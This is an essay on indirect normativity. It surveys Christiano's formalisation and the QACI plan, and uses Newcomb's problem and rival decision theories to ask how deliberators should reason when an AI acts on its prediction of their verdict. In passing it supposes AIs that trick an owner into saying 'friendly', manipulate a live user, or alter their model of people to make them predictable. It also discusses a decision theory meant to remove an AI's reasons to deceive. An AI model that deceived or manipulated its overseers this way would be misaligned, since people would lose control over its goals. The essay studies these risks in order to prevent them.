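# How deliberators should reason when an AI acts on its prediction of their verdict

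## An AI told to follow a verdict it can only predict

Indirect normativity is an approach to giving an artificial intelligence (AI) good goals by specifying a process that would find them, instead of writing the goals down. The EA Forum's reference page *Indirect normativity* gives the example of whatever a rational agent would value under ideal conditions. In some versions, the process is a long deliberation in which a person or group, with far more time and computing power than anyone actually has, works out what the AI should do, and the AI acts on what they conclude.

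The deliberation normally never takes place, so the AI has to predict how it would end. The deliberators may well know that the AI is acting on a prediction of their verdict. If so, they have a reason to consider what it will predict as well as what is best. How they should then reason is a question for decision theory, the study of rational choice under uncertainty. The question closely resembles Newcomb's problem, a puzzle about predicted choices that philosophers have disagreed about since 1969.

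### Why define a goal by a hypothetical deliberation

Nobody knows how to write out human values in a form that a machine could pursue. No programming language has a built-in term for happiness, and a definition in words uses other words that are just as hard to define. An AI could instead learn from people's reactions, but the result depends heavily on what its goal is. *Superintelligence 21*, a reading-group guide to Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, describes an owner who calls some of a machine's actions "friendly". If the machine's goal is to hear the word, it can succeed by tricking the owner into saying it. But if the machine treats the word as evidence about some further goal, the trick is useless because it only makes the evidence less reliable.

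The second design looks safer, but it needs a definition of the further thing. A hypothetical deliberation provides one by making the AI's goal whatever certain people would settle on if they thought for long enough. What people say and do now is evidence about that goal.

In Arbital's *Indirect decision theory*, Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, defines U(w), the utility of a possible world w, as how good he would judge w to be after an idealised process of reflection. An AI could then pick the action with the highest expected U. But decision theorists disagree about what "the expected utility of an action" means, so Christiano also defines U′(a) as how good he would judge the action a to be after the same reflection. The makers of an AI that maximises expected U′ need not commit to a decision theory, since he would settle that question during the reflection. Until the AI knows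 what Christiano would conclude, it acts on its best guesses.

To judge actions well, the people reflecting must understand what the actions lead to. Christiano does not think this requirement is too demanding, because they only need to be as wise as the AI. A consequence that the AI cannot foresee could not have guided it.

Designers of such a scheme can leave many hard philosophical questions for later. A commenter on *25 min talk on metaethical AI with questions from Stuart* liked Christiano's design for being "more agnostic about meta-ethics", or what moral claims are and what could make them true. But the scheme then depends entirely on the deliberation and on the AI's ability to predict where it would end.

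### Christiano's construction

*A formalization of indirect normativity* (Christiano, 2012) turned the idea into a mathematical definition. First, researchers collect high-resolution data about a real person, such as brain scans, and define H as the simplest mathematical system that fits the data. H is meant to describe that person's mind, and so to determine how they would respond to anything they might see. The definition specifies H even if nobody finds it, just as "the smallest prime above a trillion trillion" specifies a number before anyone has looked for it.

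The definition then adds a computer, T, with unlimited memory and time. No such machine could exist, but it has a short mathematical description, such as a Turing machine (the standard abstract model of a computer) with an input tape, or a formal specification of Python running with unlimited memory. T receives whatever H types, and H receives whatever T displays.

The simulated person can now run any program. A sensible first step would be to build a pleasant place to work and find company among copies of themselves, emulations of other people, or whole populations recovered from simulations of worlds like Earth. This community can take as long as it likes to work out what is good. Readers of the proposal worried that a person shut up for life with one moral question might grow resentful and answer wrongly out of spite. They also worried that someone with an unlimited computer would drift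 into amusements and never finish. Pleasant surroundings address the risk of resentment better than the risk of distraction.

When the deliberation ends, it returns a number, and the AI's goal is to make that number as high as possible. The deliberators can steer the AI with a single number because they can simulate a world with the AI in it, watch what the AI does there, and set the number accordingly. *Superintelligence 21* summarises Bostrom's simpler retelling, in which the virtual human reports a whole value function and the AI pursues that.

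The AI reasons about the result of H and T without running them, which would be impossible if the definition includes a computer of unlimited power. Anyone can know that seven to the trillionth power is odd without multiplying it out. Similarly, people can be confident today that a long and careful deliberation would not lead to a verdict in favour of torture. An AI that reasons as well as people do could reach the same belief by building its own model of human judgement or by asking someone. If it can predict the outcome at all, it would start from crude beliefs like this one and refine them.

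Christiano claimed that the construction was, to his knowledge, the first precise specification of a goal that "does not obviously lead to terrible consequences" when an AI pursues it without caveats. He did not think it adequately solved the problem of controlling AI.

### The question-answer counterfactual interval

A later scheme, the question-answer counterfactual interval (QACI), does not use the brain scan. Tamsin Leake describes it in *an Evangelion dialogue explaining the QACI alignment plan* as a goal for an AI that consists entirely of mathematics. Leake works at Orthogonal, a research organisation that wants AIs to have such goals because human concepts inside an AI may break or change as the AI learns.

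Some time before the AI's launch, a user's computer generates a file of random data, a gigabyte or more, called the question. The user looks at it and can save a second file, the answer, within a set time. In the real world the question is noise, and nothing of interest happens. But such a long string of noise is very unlikely to appear anywhere else, so a formula can use it to locate this user, at this moment, among all the worlds that a computation could produce. The formula then describes the same world with the noise replaced by a readable text. The AI's goal refers to the answer the user would have saved in that case.

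Suppose the text asks for an action that saves the world. The user thinks about it and writes notes on their progress, which become the question in a new interval. There the same user, back at the same starting moment, reads the notes and continues. A long enough chain amounts to a very long reflection, although nobody in it experiences more than one interval and only what fits in the file passes to the next. The chain stops when an answer begins with an agreed phrase that marks it as final. The rest of that answer mathematically defines a score for each action available to the AI.

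In Leake and Persson's fuller version, *formalizing the QACI alignment formal-goal*, the AI makes its best guess at which action has the highest expected score, returns that one action, and halts. Leake expects the action to be building and launching a better AI. A weaker system might return something more modest, and Orthogonal gives the example of written advice for human readers.

QACI works only if the user knows the plan. The user must check whether the question looks random, recognise a readable one as the sign of a counterfactual interval, and answer in earnest. Someone who knew nothing of the plan and found an odd sentence in a file of noise would probably close the file. QACI therefore requires people to know that their deliberation is hypothetical and that an AI is guessing its outcome, whereas Christiano's construction only makes this likely. (Christiano's simulated person would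 soon work it out, because no real room contains a computer with unlimited computing power.) Leake and Persson would also inform the AI, giving it data that include a full explanation of the plan, its own code and a copy of Wikipedia.

Leake puts the interval in the AI's past to prevent manipulation. An AI that questioned a living user could manipulate them into giving whatever answer made its work easiest, but it cannot do this to someone who answered before its launch. People dispute whether this rules out every way the AI could influence the answer.

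Both schemes assume an AI that faithfully pursues a goal stated in mathematics. Leake treats building such an AI as a separate, hard problem. Some critics reply that anyone able to solve it would already have solved most of the alignment problem. They may be right, but the deliberators' position is still worth understanding, because it recurs wherever an AI must follow a conclusion that it has to predict.

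### Who knows what, and what the AI acts on

In all such schemes, the *deliberators* are the people, real or simulated, whose conclusion the AI is told to follow. Their *verdict* is the final output of the deliberation, which may be an instruction, a number, a ranking of outcomes or a utility function. The *predictor* is the AI, which estimates the verdict and acts on its estimate. Its *accuracy* is the probability that its prediction matches the deliberators' actual verdict.

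The deliberators know that the AI will act on its prediction of their verdict whether or not anyone ever carries out the deliberation, and that nobody will tell it the actual verdict. They do not know what it has predicted. The AI has every reason to predict well, since the true verdict defines its goal, but only the prediction affects the world. If the prediction is wrong, the AI does something the deliberators would not have asked for.

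Write v for the verdict and v̂ for the AI's prediction of it. The value of the outcome, as the deliberators see it, then has two parts:

value = W(v̂) + s(v)

W(v̂) is the value of what the AI does based on its prediction. The second part, s(v), is the *local stake*, meaning anything the deliberators gain or lose by a verdict apart from what the AI does. For example, a careful verdict might take them ten more years of work, when they could give a careless one today. Such stakes are small compared with the fate of the world, but they need not be zero. The formula is a simplification, because an AI that is unsure of the verdict may act on a spread of possible verdicts at once, and v̂ then has to represent that spread.

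The designers cannot easily settle in advance how the deliberators should reason, because they hope to leave decision theory to the deliberation. Christiano's U′ does this by design, and *a rough sketch of formal aligned AI using QACI* raises the possibility of doing the same in Leake's scheme, by having the past user choose the AI's decision theory. The deliberators therefore have to make a choice that the AI predicts, without yet having a theory of how to make such choices.

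### Newcomb's problem

Philosophers studied a choice with this structure long before anyone applied it to AI. *Newcomb's Problem and Two Principles of Choice* (Nozick 1969) describes a being whose ability to predict your choices you trust enormously. As far as you know, it has never been wrong about you. *What Nozick Did for Decision Theory* (Schmidtz and Wright 2008) gives the usual payoffs. A transparent box holds $1,000, and an opaque box holds either $1 million or nothing. You may take the opaque box alone or take both. The being has already made its prediction and put the million in the opaque box if and only if it predicted that you would take that box alone.

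| | The being predicted one box | The being predicted both boxes |
|---|---|---|
| You take the opaque box only | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| You take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

One argument for taking both boxes, which decision theorists call the dominance argument, is that doing so leaves you $1,000 better off whether or not the money is in the opaque box. Nothing you do now will change whether it is there. If it is, taking both boxes gets you $1,001,000, while taking only the opaque box gets you $1,000,000. If it is not, taking both gets you $1,000, while taking only the opaque box gets you nothing.

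The other argument starts from the being's record of predictions. Suppose it is right 99 per cent of the time, whichever choice people make. Of those who take one box, 99 in 100 find the million, for an average of $990,000. Of those who take both, only 1 in 100 finds it, for an average of $11,000. On this reckoning you should take one box, even if the being predicts only slightly better than a coin toss. With an accuracy of p, taking one box averages p × $1,000,000 and taking both averages $1,000 + (1 − p) × $1,000,000, so one box has the higher average whenever p is above 0.5005.

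Each argument looks sound by itself, and they recommend opposite acts. Sjölander (2026), in *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory*, writes the payoff as a single equation that makes the likeness to the deliberators' case easy to see:

U = xA + z(1 − Y)

Here x is the small sum and z the large one. A is 1 if you take both boxes and 0 if you take one, and Y is 1 if the being predicted both and 0 if it predicted one. The large sum depends only on the prediction and the small sum only on the act, just as W depends on the predicted verdict and s depends on the actual verdict. The ten years of work saved by a careless verdict correspond to the extra $1,000, and a world run by an AI that expected a careful verdict corresponds to the million.

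### Three ways to reason

The two arguments use two different notions of expected utility. The evidential expected utility of an act a is the average utility among the cases in which the agent does a:

E(U | A = a) = Σ u × P(U = u | A = a), summed over the possible utilities u

The causal expected utility of a is the average that would result if something outside the situation set the act to a and left alone everything that the act does not cause:

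E(U(a)) = Σ u × P(U(a) = u), summed in the same way

U(a) is the utility the agent would get under that intervention. Evidential decision theory recommends the act that maximizes the first formula, and causal decision theory recommends the act that maximizes the second.

The formulas can rank acts differently when an act is a sign of something it does not cause. Sjölander illustrates this with a standard example, the smoking lesion. A genetic lesion makes people more inclined to smoke and also gives them cancer, while smoking, in many versions of the story, is pleasant and harmless. Smokers get cancer more often because more of them carry the lesion, so E(U | A = smoke) can be lower than the evidential value of not smoking. But making everyone smoke would not give anyone the lesion, so E(U(smoke)) is higher than the causal value of not smoking.

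In Newcomb's problem, the evidential formula gives the averages above, $990,000 for taking one box and $11,000 for taking both. For the causal formula, let q be the probability that the million is already in the box. Taking one box is worth q × $1,000,000, and taking both is worth q × $1,000,000 + $1,000. Taking both is therefore worth $1,000 more whatever q is, as in the dominance argument.

Deliberators who use *causal reasoning* judge a verdict only by what giving it would cause. If they use *evidential reasoning*, they judge it by how good the world probably is, given that they reach that verdict.

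The formulas above compare single acts, but one can also compare whole ways of deciding. Sjölander asks which way of reasoning a policy-maker should teach an entire population to make people richer in Newcomb's problem. The answer depends on how much the teaching changes the predictions. Let Δ be the increase in the chance that the predictor predicts two boxes when people are taught causal rather than evidential reasoning. If the predictor is accurate enough for evidential reasoners to take one box, causal reasoners end up richer when Δ is below x/z and poorer when it is above. With the usual payoffs, x/z is one in a thousand. The teaching might not change the predictions at all if they are based only on age and education, but it very probably would if they are based on brain activity.

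The third way of reasoning, *updateless reasoning*, also concerns rules rather than single acts. Deliberators who reason this way follow the policy that looked best before they learned which situation they were in. A policy is a rule that fixes the verdict for each situation they might face.

The deliberators therefore have to decide first which of these three ways of reasoning to use. They also have to decide whether to hedge, which means changing the verdict to allow for the chance that the AI mispredicts it. Since the AI can act well only on a verdict it can foresee, they may want to make their reasoning easy to predict, even if that might make it somewhat worse. If they do any of this, their verdict may no longer be sincere. A sincere verdict states what they judge best, with no adjustment for how the AI will predict it.

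## Causal reasoning and whether the verdict causes the AI's action

Causal reasoners judge a verdict by its effects, so they need to know whether it has any. That depends on when the AI acts and whether anyone ever carries out the deliberation.

An AI might run the deliberation itself, wait for the verdict and then act on it, in which case the verdict causes the action. Deliberators who reason causally then weigh the ten years of work that a careful verdict takes against the good it would do, and they do the work. An AI could run a short deliberation among simulated people this way, but not Christiano's construction, because that includes an unlimited computer.

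In another case, the AI acts before real people deliberate. Suppose its makers tell it to follow whatever a committee will conclude in ten years, and nobody will report the conclusion to it. The AI studies the members, predicts their conclusion and acts today. By the time the committee meets, nothing the members say can change what the AI did. They face Newcomb's problem, with the AI's action in place of the opaque box's contents.

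In Christiano's construction and in QACI, nobody deliberates outside the AI's own reasoning. If the AI predicts the verdict by simulating the deliberators in detail, the simulated deliberators exist and their verdict causes the AI's action. If it uses general inference instead, no one deliberates at all, but the AI must still work out how the people in the definition would reason. Those people would wonder whether their verdict causes anything, so the AI's prediction depends on what they would decide about that.

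### Care or haste

If the committee's members have no local stake, the value of the outcome is W(v̂), which depends only on the prediction. Gallow's *Decision and Foreknowledge* describes a choice with the same structure. You may take either the left box or the right box, and their contents are identical. Each box holds $100 if a predictor whose accuracy you do not doubt foresaw that you would take the left box, and $10 if it foresaw that you would take the right. Evidential reasoning favours the left box, since people who take it get $100. Under causal reasoning, each box is worth $100 times your confidence that you will take the left box plus $10 times your confidence that you will take the right, so you have no reason to prefer either.

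Gallow thinks the left box tempts people because leaning towards it gives them control over what they should believe about the money, which they confuse with control over the money itself. To correct this, Gallow suggests imagining that you can see inside the boxes while a friend chooses. A friend who reasons evidentially would pay up to $90 for the left box, and you would see them wasting that money whatever the boxes held.

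Causal reasoners with no local stake are therefore indifferent between all verdicts, including one that tells the AI to cure diseases and one that tells it to do nothing. This indifference may be harmless, because people tend to answer questions they are asked, and if every verdict is equally good they may as well give a sincere one. An AI that knew this would predict a sincere verdict. But their reasoning gives them no reason to prefer a sincere verdict, so even a slight preference about what to say, or how long to deliberate, will determine their verdict.

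Suppose that careful deliberation costs the deliberators 1 unit of value, and that the world gains 100 if the AI predicted care.

| | The AI predicted care | The AI predicted haste |
|---|---|---|
| The deliberators are careful | 99 | −1 |
| The deliberators are hasty | 100 | 0 |

Haste is better by 1 in both columns, so causal reasoners choose it. An accurate predictor foresees this, and the causal reasoners end up with 0. Deliberators whom the AI could expect to be careful would have ended up with 99. Evidential and updateless reasoners usually choose care here. Raising the stakes for the world does not change the causal reasoners' choice, because haste would still be better by 1 even if the world stood to gain a million.

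The local stake could also be much larger than 1. The readers who feared that Christiano's deliberators would drift into amusements were worried about weakness of will. Causal reasoning would give even strong-willed deliberators an argument for delay. They could argue that another century of amusement would not harm the world because the AI has already acted on its prediction, and the same argument would be just as good a century later.

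### The case for haste

Causal reasoners have a serious defence of this result. Neal (2026), in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, considers predictors that could exist today, which sort people by education, age or crude brain measurements and predict that each person will do what most people in their category have done. Such predictors need to be only slightly better than chance for evidential and causal reasoning to lead to different choices. Neal argues that people facing them should take both boxes, for the same reason they should smoke in the smoking lesion case. The choice and the bad outcome are correlated because something in the person's background causes both, and giving up the $1,000 does not change that background.

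Neal invents an impersonal version of Newcomb's problem, in which the predictor makes one prediction for a whole population. Everyone knows that either 80 per cent or 20 per cent of the population would take one box, but only the predictor, which has studied a sample, knows which. If one-boxers are the majority, it puts the million in everyone's opaque box, and otherwise it leaves them all empty. Someone who takes one box should suspect that they are typical, and so be 80 per cent confident of finding the million. Evidential reasoning therefore still favours one box. Yet people who take both boxes always leave with $1,000 more than people who take one. In the ordinary version, one-boxers can ask two-boxers why they are not rich, but they cannot do so here, because either everyone gets the million or no one does.

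An AI that predicts a deliberation from what it knows about people in general resembles the impersonal predictor. It would predict much the same conclusion for any group of thoughtful people, however diligent that group is. If thoughtful people are mostly careful, a hasty group gets the benefit of being predicted to be careful without the effort.

Neal also stresses that Newcomb's problem separates the two theories only if people can think at length after the predictor has filled the boxes, because earlier thinking might have influenced the prediction. The philosopher Wolfgang Spohn holds that people have in effect chosen before the prediction, since later reflection only brings out a view they already held. Neal replies that people can reconsider and come to a quite different view. Indirect normativity gives deliberators a very long time to think because their present views may be wrong,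 so its supporters can hardly assume that this thinking will change nothing.

Before the AI gathers its data, people can still improve its prediction by becoming more conscientious. This applies to someone who expects a brain scan next month, and to a QACI user before the question appears. People who reason causally have reason to do this, since giving up 1 could bring a gain of 100. Once the AI has its data, they no longer have a causal reason to be careful, and will be careful only if the habit has stuck.

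### Deliberators who might be inside the prediction

Neal thinks people should take one box when the predictor simulates their thoughts. Neal argues that a predictor that is right 9,999 times in 10,000 would have to simulate them, because a stray memory or a broken pencil lead can change a decision. Neal assumes functionalism, the view that having a mind means carrying out the right functions, whether in a brain or a computer. On that view, the simulated person is conscious and has the same thoughts as the original, so anyone who faces the choice does not know whether they are the original or the copy. This is called self-locating uncertainty.

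This changes the causal calculation. The copy's choice determines the prediction, so the copy's choice does cause the AI's action. Let q be the chance that a deliberator is inside the prediction. Care then causes a gain of 100 with probability q, and it costs 1 in any case:

expected gain from care = 100q − 1

Causal reasoning therefore favours care whenever q is above 0.01, and at even odds care is better by 49. If only the original bears the burden, the threshold falls to 1 in 101. In Newcomb's problem, with the usual sums and even odds, Neal finds that taking one box is better by $499,500 under causal reasoning.

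Neal and the computer scientist Scott Aaronson both put forward the basic idea about twenty years ago. Others had come close earlier, including the philosopher David Lewis, who in 1979 described simulation as the best method of prediction and imagined a replica of himself facing a replica of his predicament. Neal finds it strange that Lewis and others who discussed such predictors did not ask how a person could know they were not the replica.

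The argument works only if the predictor simulates the deliberators, and a good record does not prove that it does. Fusco (2023), in *Absolution of a Causal Decision Theorist*, quotes the philosopher Robert Stalnaker, whose first reaction to Newcomb's problem was that almost everyone would take both boxes, so a predictor could say "both" every time and be right about 90 per cent of the time. Fusco rules out such predictors by requiring accuracy whichever act a person performs, but nothing guarantees that an AI would meet this requirement. If the deliberators were known to be causal reasoners, the AI might predict haste without simulating anyone, and it would be right. Still, with one copy and one original, deliberators should be careful if they think it more than about 2 per cent likely that the AI simulates them.

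A deliberator's verdict seems even more likely to cause the AI's action when nobody deliberates outside the AI's reasoning, because any deliberator who exists is then inside the prediction. A QACI user who finds a readable question knows that this is not the actual interval, in which the file held noise. If they are conscious and thinking about the question, an AI is probably simulating them, and their answer matters.

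Christiano's deliberators have an unlimited computer, so they could test whether an AI is simulating them. For example, they could ask the computer to factor a number far too large for any physical machine to factor, then check the answer. Correct factors would show that no AI in the physical world was simulating them, and q would fall to almost zero. An AI could work out that the people in the definition would get correct factors, since the definition gives them the computer. Causal reasoners who ran this test would then have no reason to be careful, and the AI could foresee that too. Self-locating uncertainty therefore protects Christiano's scheme less well than it protects QACI, whose user has an ordinary computer.

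The copy must resemble the original closely enough that neither can tell which one it is. If the simulation were so crude that the copies could tell they were simulated, they would be careful while the originals were hasty, and the AI would mispredict. The causal advantage of taking one box, however, is the same at every level of accuracy in Neal's calculation, because the copy's choice settles the prediction whatever the original goes on to do. Neal leaves open whether two identical computer programs in identical surroundings would be two conscious beings or one, which could also affect the odds of being the copy.

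The argument is less secure if the AI runs several simulations and goes with the majority. Neal works through a case with three. One simulated person's choice then matters only if the other two disagree. If all the copies are sure to be careful, no single copy makes any difference, and each has a reason to be hasty. The solution is for everyone to choose at random with a strong bias. In the care-or-haste example, if each deliberator is careful with probability p and only the original bears the cost, the expected gain from care is:

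¾ × 2p(1 − p) × 100 − ¼

This expression is zero when p is about 0.998 and when p is about 0.002. Deliberators who are careful with the higher probability have no reason to change. But if they think the others are careful with a probability below the lower value, they should be hasty too, because one careful copy cannot make a majority. Causal reasoning can therefore support near-certain care or complete haste, depending on what the deliberators expect of one another.

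Gallow has a simpler example of advice that depends on what people expect to do. A fairy godmother has left you a cake in either Aleppo or Damascus, whichever she predicted you would visit. If you reason causally, you should go to whichever city you expect to visit, because the cake is probably there. Gallow regards this dependence on your expectations as a real fault in causal decision theory, though one that arises as much with ordinary predictors as with exotic ones.

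The copies must also care about the world outside. Neal concedes that a copy who cared only about itself should ignore the chance of being a copy, because the predictor will presumably switch it off whatever it chooses. But Neal doubts that anyone would be so indifferent to a person with almost identical thoughts. Deliberators also have reason to care because the designers chose them to judge what would be good for the outside world. They might lose touch with it after centuries in a community where everyone is simulated. But at even odds, they would have to value the outside world at less than a fiftieth of its worth before haste was the better choice.

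### Learning what the AI will do

Christiano's deliberators can simulate a world with the AI in it, so they might see the AI's prediction before they give their verdict. Gallow considers how people should decide when they have foreknowledge, meaning knowledge of future events that is caused by those events. In Gallow's examples, it comes from an oracle. Suppose you can have $1 or $100, and the oracle tells you that you will take the $1. You should still take the $100. If you do, then either the oracle was wrong or you misremembered, so you never knew that you would take the $1. Similarly, seeing that the AI predicted a foolish verdict gives the deliberators no reason to return it.

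Causal reasoners are still hasty when they see the prediction. If the AI predicted care, being hasty leaves them better off by 1 and makes the prediction false. If it predicted haste, they are hasty too. So a prediction they will see can be correct only if it predicts haste.

They might instead learn that the world will turn out well, and conclude that they need not take care. Whether this is a mistake depends on when the AI acts. Gallow describes a pauper who must go into battle tomorrow, with a 10 per cent chance of surviving without armour and a 90 per cent chance with it. An oracle says that the pauper will survive. The pauper would be wrong to infer that the armour is unnecessary, because it may be why the pauper survives. Deliberators would make the same mistake if the AI were waiting for their verdict, since their care might make the world turn out well. If the AI has already acted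 on a prediction, their care cannot be the cause, and causal reasoners may treat it as unnecessary.

### Whether self-knowledge breaks the link

Reasoning evidentially might not help deliberators avoid these results. The philosophers Ellery Eells and Richard Jeffrey argued in the early 1980s that evidential reasoners who know their own beliefs and desires would also take both boxes. They assumed that the prediction is linked to the choice only through those beliefs and desires. If so, your choice is evidence of what the predictor saw in your mind only until you know your beliefs and desires yourself.

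In the care-or-haste example, evidential reasoning favors care as long as the probability that the AI predicted care is more than 0.01 higher if the deliberators are careful than if they are hasty. If introspection shrinks the difference below 0.01, evidential reasoners also choose haste.

The philosopher Brian Skyrms showed that they might never get that far. He modelled deliberation as people gradually leaning towards whichever option currently looks better, and assumed that the gap closes only as they become certain of what they will do. Deliberators who start out undecided see a large gap, so they drift towards care. As they grow surer that they will be careful, the gap shrinks and haste starts to look attractive. They stop where the two options look equally good, when they are almost sure that they will be careful.

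Huttegger (2023), in *Reconciling Evidential and Causal Decision Theory*, sees no reason for deliberators to stop thinking when two options look equally good, because they may still have more to learn about themselves. In Huttegger's model, self-examination keeps closing the gap whether or not the person is close to a decision. People may drift towards one box at first, but wherever they began, they end up certain that they will take both. This small change to the model removes Skyrms's sticking point. The result depends on assuming that self-examination keeps closing the gap, which the model does not establish.

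Huttegger accepts that the assumption sometimes fails. The gap can stay open if you believe that the predictor knows more about how you make decisions than you do. Huttegger calls this a failure of integrity, meaning that something other than your beliefs, desires and standards of choice influences what you do. Neal suggests that this could easily happen, because people with the same beliefs and desires can still differ in their decision rule, and a predictor could exploit that difference. Neal suspects that the appeal to introspection is an attempt to explain, without mentioning causes, a judgement that people really make by thinking about causes.

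The deliberators would have far more time to study themselves than anyone has had, so an AI that relied on crude generalisations would know little about them that they didn't already know. An AI that simulated the whole deliberation would know the outcome before they could. On evidential reasoning, a gap of two percentage points would be enough to make care the better choice. Introspection therefore supports haste mainly when the AI predicts by inference rather than simulation, which is also when Neal recommends taking both boxes.

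### A deliberator who thinks it cannot influence anyone

*LCDT, A Myopic Decision Theory* proposes a version of causal reasoning that would give AIs no reason to deceive people. When an agent using LCDT, or "lonely" causal decision theory, makes a decision, it looks in its causal model of the world for every path from that decision to a decision by another agent. It cuts the last link in each path and fills in what the other agent will do from fixed expectations. It treats its own later decisions the same way. At other times, the agent can know that its actions influence people. But when it chooses, it assumes that they don't, so it expects a lie to have no effect and has no reason to tell one.

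LCDT has a serious drawback. An LCDT agent would have no reason to ask someone to open a door. If a person grades its answers and its goal is to get high grades, it has no preference among answers, because it expects the same grade whichever one it gives.

A deliberator who used LCDT would be in a similar position. The verdict can affect the world only through the AI's decision, and LCDT assumes that one's actions don't influence other agents' decisions. The deliberator would therefore think the verdict had no effect, even if the AI were waiting to carry it out. Self-locating uncertainty would not help, since a copy inside the prediction also affects the world only through the AI's decision. Taking care would always seem to lose 1 and gain nothing. A QACI user who followed LCDT would do worse still, because the long chain of reflection depends on notes written for a later interval, and the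 user would not expect the notes to influence anyone who read them. But an LCDT deliberator with no local stake would have no reason to give a strategic verdict, and could give a sincere one as readily as any other.

All this depends on which parts of the model the deliberator labels as agents. If the deliberator labels the AI as a mere mechanism, they cut no link and are back to ordinary causal reasoning. The proposal has the same weakness in its intended use, because an AI that models a person as a collection of mechanical parts could still have reasons to deceive that person. A commenter on *LCDT, A Myopic Decision Theory* adds that the labels may be hard to apply to a learned model, where a single variable might represent both people and the objects around them.

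LCDT suits the predictor better than the deliberators. One of its test cases is an AI that must give the answer HCH would give. HCH is an idealised form of reflection in which a person answers a question with help from copies of themselves, who can consult further copies. Suppose the AI can alter its own model of HCH. An ordinary causal reasoner would change the model so that the people in it always gave the same answer, which would make them easy to predict. An LCDT agent would leave the model alone, because it does not expect the change to affect what those people decide.

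## Evidential and updateless reasoning about the verdict

Deliberators who reason evidentially treat their own choice as news about what the AI predicted. In the care-or-haste example, careful deliberation costs 1, and the world gains 100 if the AI predicted care. Let p be the AI's accuracy, and suppose it predicts careful and hasty groups equally well. If the deliberators are careful, the AI predicted care with probability p. If they are hasty, it predicted care only by mistake, with probability 1 − p. The two choices are then worth:

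care: 100p − 1

haste: 100(1 − p)

Care is better whenever p, the AI's accuracy, is above 0.505. At an accuracy of 0.9, care is worth 89 and haste 10. A larger local stake raises the threshold. If care meant losing 20 locally, it would be better only if the accuracy were above 0.6, and if it meant losing 100 or more, no accuracy would be high enough.

Almost any useful predictor would seem to be accurate with probability above 0.505, but a good overall record is not enough to make care the better choice. Suppose the AI is right about careful groups with probability c and about hasty groups with probability h. Care is then better only if c + h is above 1.01. If the AI predicted haste for everyone, like the predictor in Stalnaker's example that always predicts two boxes, c would be 0 and h would be 1, so c + h would be only 1 however good the AI's overall record.

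### If the deliberators can see what the AI has done

A committee that meets ten years after the AI acted would know from the news what it did. Suppose the AI helped, giving the world the full 100. Then it must have predicted care. Haste is still better by 1, as it would be if the AI had not helped. Evidential reasoners therefore choose haste whatever they see, just as causal reasoners do, because their choice is evidence about the prediction only while they don't know what the prediction was. An accurate AI foresees this and does not help.

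Yudkowsky and Soares (2017), in *Functional Decision Theory*, discuss the same situation as a version of Newcomb's problem with two transparent boxes, which they credit to Gary Drescher. One box holds $1,000. A predictor puts $1 million in the other if and only if it predicts that you will leave the $1,000 behind when you see both boxes full. Causal and evidential reasoners would both take the $1,000 even then, so they almost always find the other box empty.

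Yudkowsky and Soares point out that evidential reasoners would give up value here to avoid learning what the AI did. If the AI's accuracy is 0.99, a committee that never finds out will be careful and can expect 98, while one that looks will be hasty and can expect 1. An evidential committee should therefore be willing to give up as much as 97 to avoid finding out, which conflicts with its job of learning as much as possible.

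Updateless reasoners compare policies instead. Suppose the AI helps if and only if it predicts that the deliberators would be careful after seeing that it had helped. They have four policies to choose from:

| Policy | Expected value | At an accuracy of 0.99 |
|---|---|---|
| Careful only if the AI helped | 99p | 98.01 |
| Always careful | 100p − 1 | 98 |
| Always hasty | 100(1 − p) | 1 |
| Hasty only if the AI helped | 100 − 101p | 0.01 |

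Being careful only if the AI helped is the best policy whenever p is above about 0.5025. Updateless deliberators therefore do the ten years of work even after seeing that the world has already gained its 100. They accept that the work adds nothing to what the AI did, but they judge the policy from the standpoint they had before learning whether the AI helped. From that standpoint, a policy of being hasty after the AI has helped is worse, because groups with that policy seldom get the AI's help.

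This difference matters for a real committee, and for Christiano's deliberators, who can simulate a world with the AI in it. It matters less for QACI, because the user answers before the AI exists and has only an ordinary computer.

### Choosing a policy from the prior

Wei Dai set out the idea in a post on the forum LessWrong on 13 August 2009. According to the *Timeline of decision theory*, the post did not yet use the name "updateless decision theory". LessWrong's *Updateless Decision Theory* defines the optimal agent as the one with the best mapping from observations to actions, as judged by its prior beliefs. McAllister (2011), in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*, gives the calculation. Before receiving any input, the agent works out the expected utility of every possible mapping f:

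EU(f) = Σ M(f, E) × U(E), summed over the possible histories E

M(f, E) is how likely the agent thinks history E is if it follows f, and U(E) is how good that history would be. The agent finds the mapping f* with the highest expected utility. When an input X arrives, it returns f*(X) without calculating expected utilities again. For the deliberators, X is whatever they learn about their situation, including what the AI has done, and f*(X) is the verdict.

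An updateless agent still uses evidence. In Dai's example, an AI must predict the colour of each ball drawn from an urn of five red and five white balls. The best mapping from observations to predictions makes each prediction depend on the balls drawn so far, so the AI makes the same predictions as an agent that updates its beliefs in the usual way. The two kinds of agent act differently only when what an agent would do in one situation affects what happens in another.

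Functional decision theory, which Yudkowsky and Soares proposed in 2017, treats a decision, like a calculator's display, as the output of a function. Two working calculators both show 7336 when people enter 6288 + 1048, although neither affects the other. Yudkowsky and Soares say that both displays *subjunctively depend* on the same function. Their theory recommends choosing the output that would be best given everything that depends on the function. An accurate AI contains a model of how the deliberators reason, so when they imagine reaching a different verdict, they should also imagine that the AI predicted a different one.

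The formulas for causal and functional decision theory look much alike. V is the value of the outcome, x is what the agent has observed, and "do" means setting something from outside, as in the causal formula for Newcomb's problem:

causal: E(V | do(act = a), observation = x)

functional: E(V | do(output of the procedure on input x = a))

A causal reasoner first accepts that x is true and then considers changing the act, whereas a functional reasoner uses x only to identify which output is at issue. If the boxes are transparent and the predictor is right 99 per cent of the time, taking one box after seeing the million is worth about $990,000 under the functional formula, and taking both is worth $11,000.

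Functional decision theory also disagrees with evidential reasoning when a choice is a sign of something it doesn't affect. Yudkowsky and Soares describe a householder who has heard a rumour of termites, which would do $1,000,000 of damage. An honest and accurate predictor finds out whether the rumour is true and sends a letter asking for $1,000 only if either the house is sound and the householder will pay, or it has termites and the householder won't. An evidential reasoner who receives the letter will pay, because paying means the house is sound. A functional reasoner refuses, because paying affects which letters arrive but not whether the house has termites. Anyone able to choose what news reached a group of evidential deliberators could exploit them in the same way.

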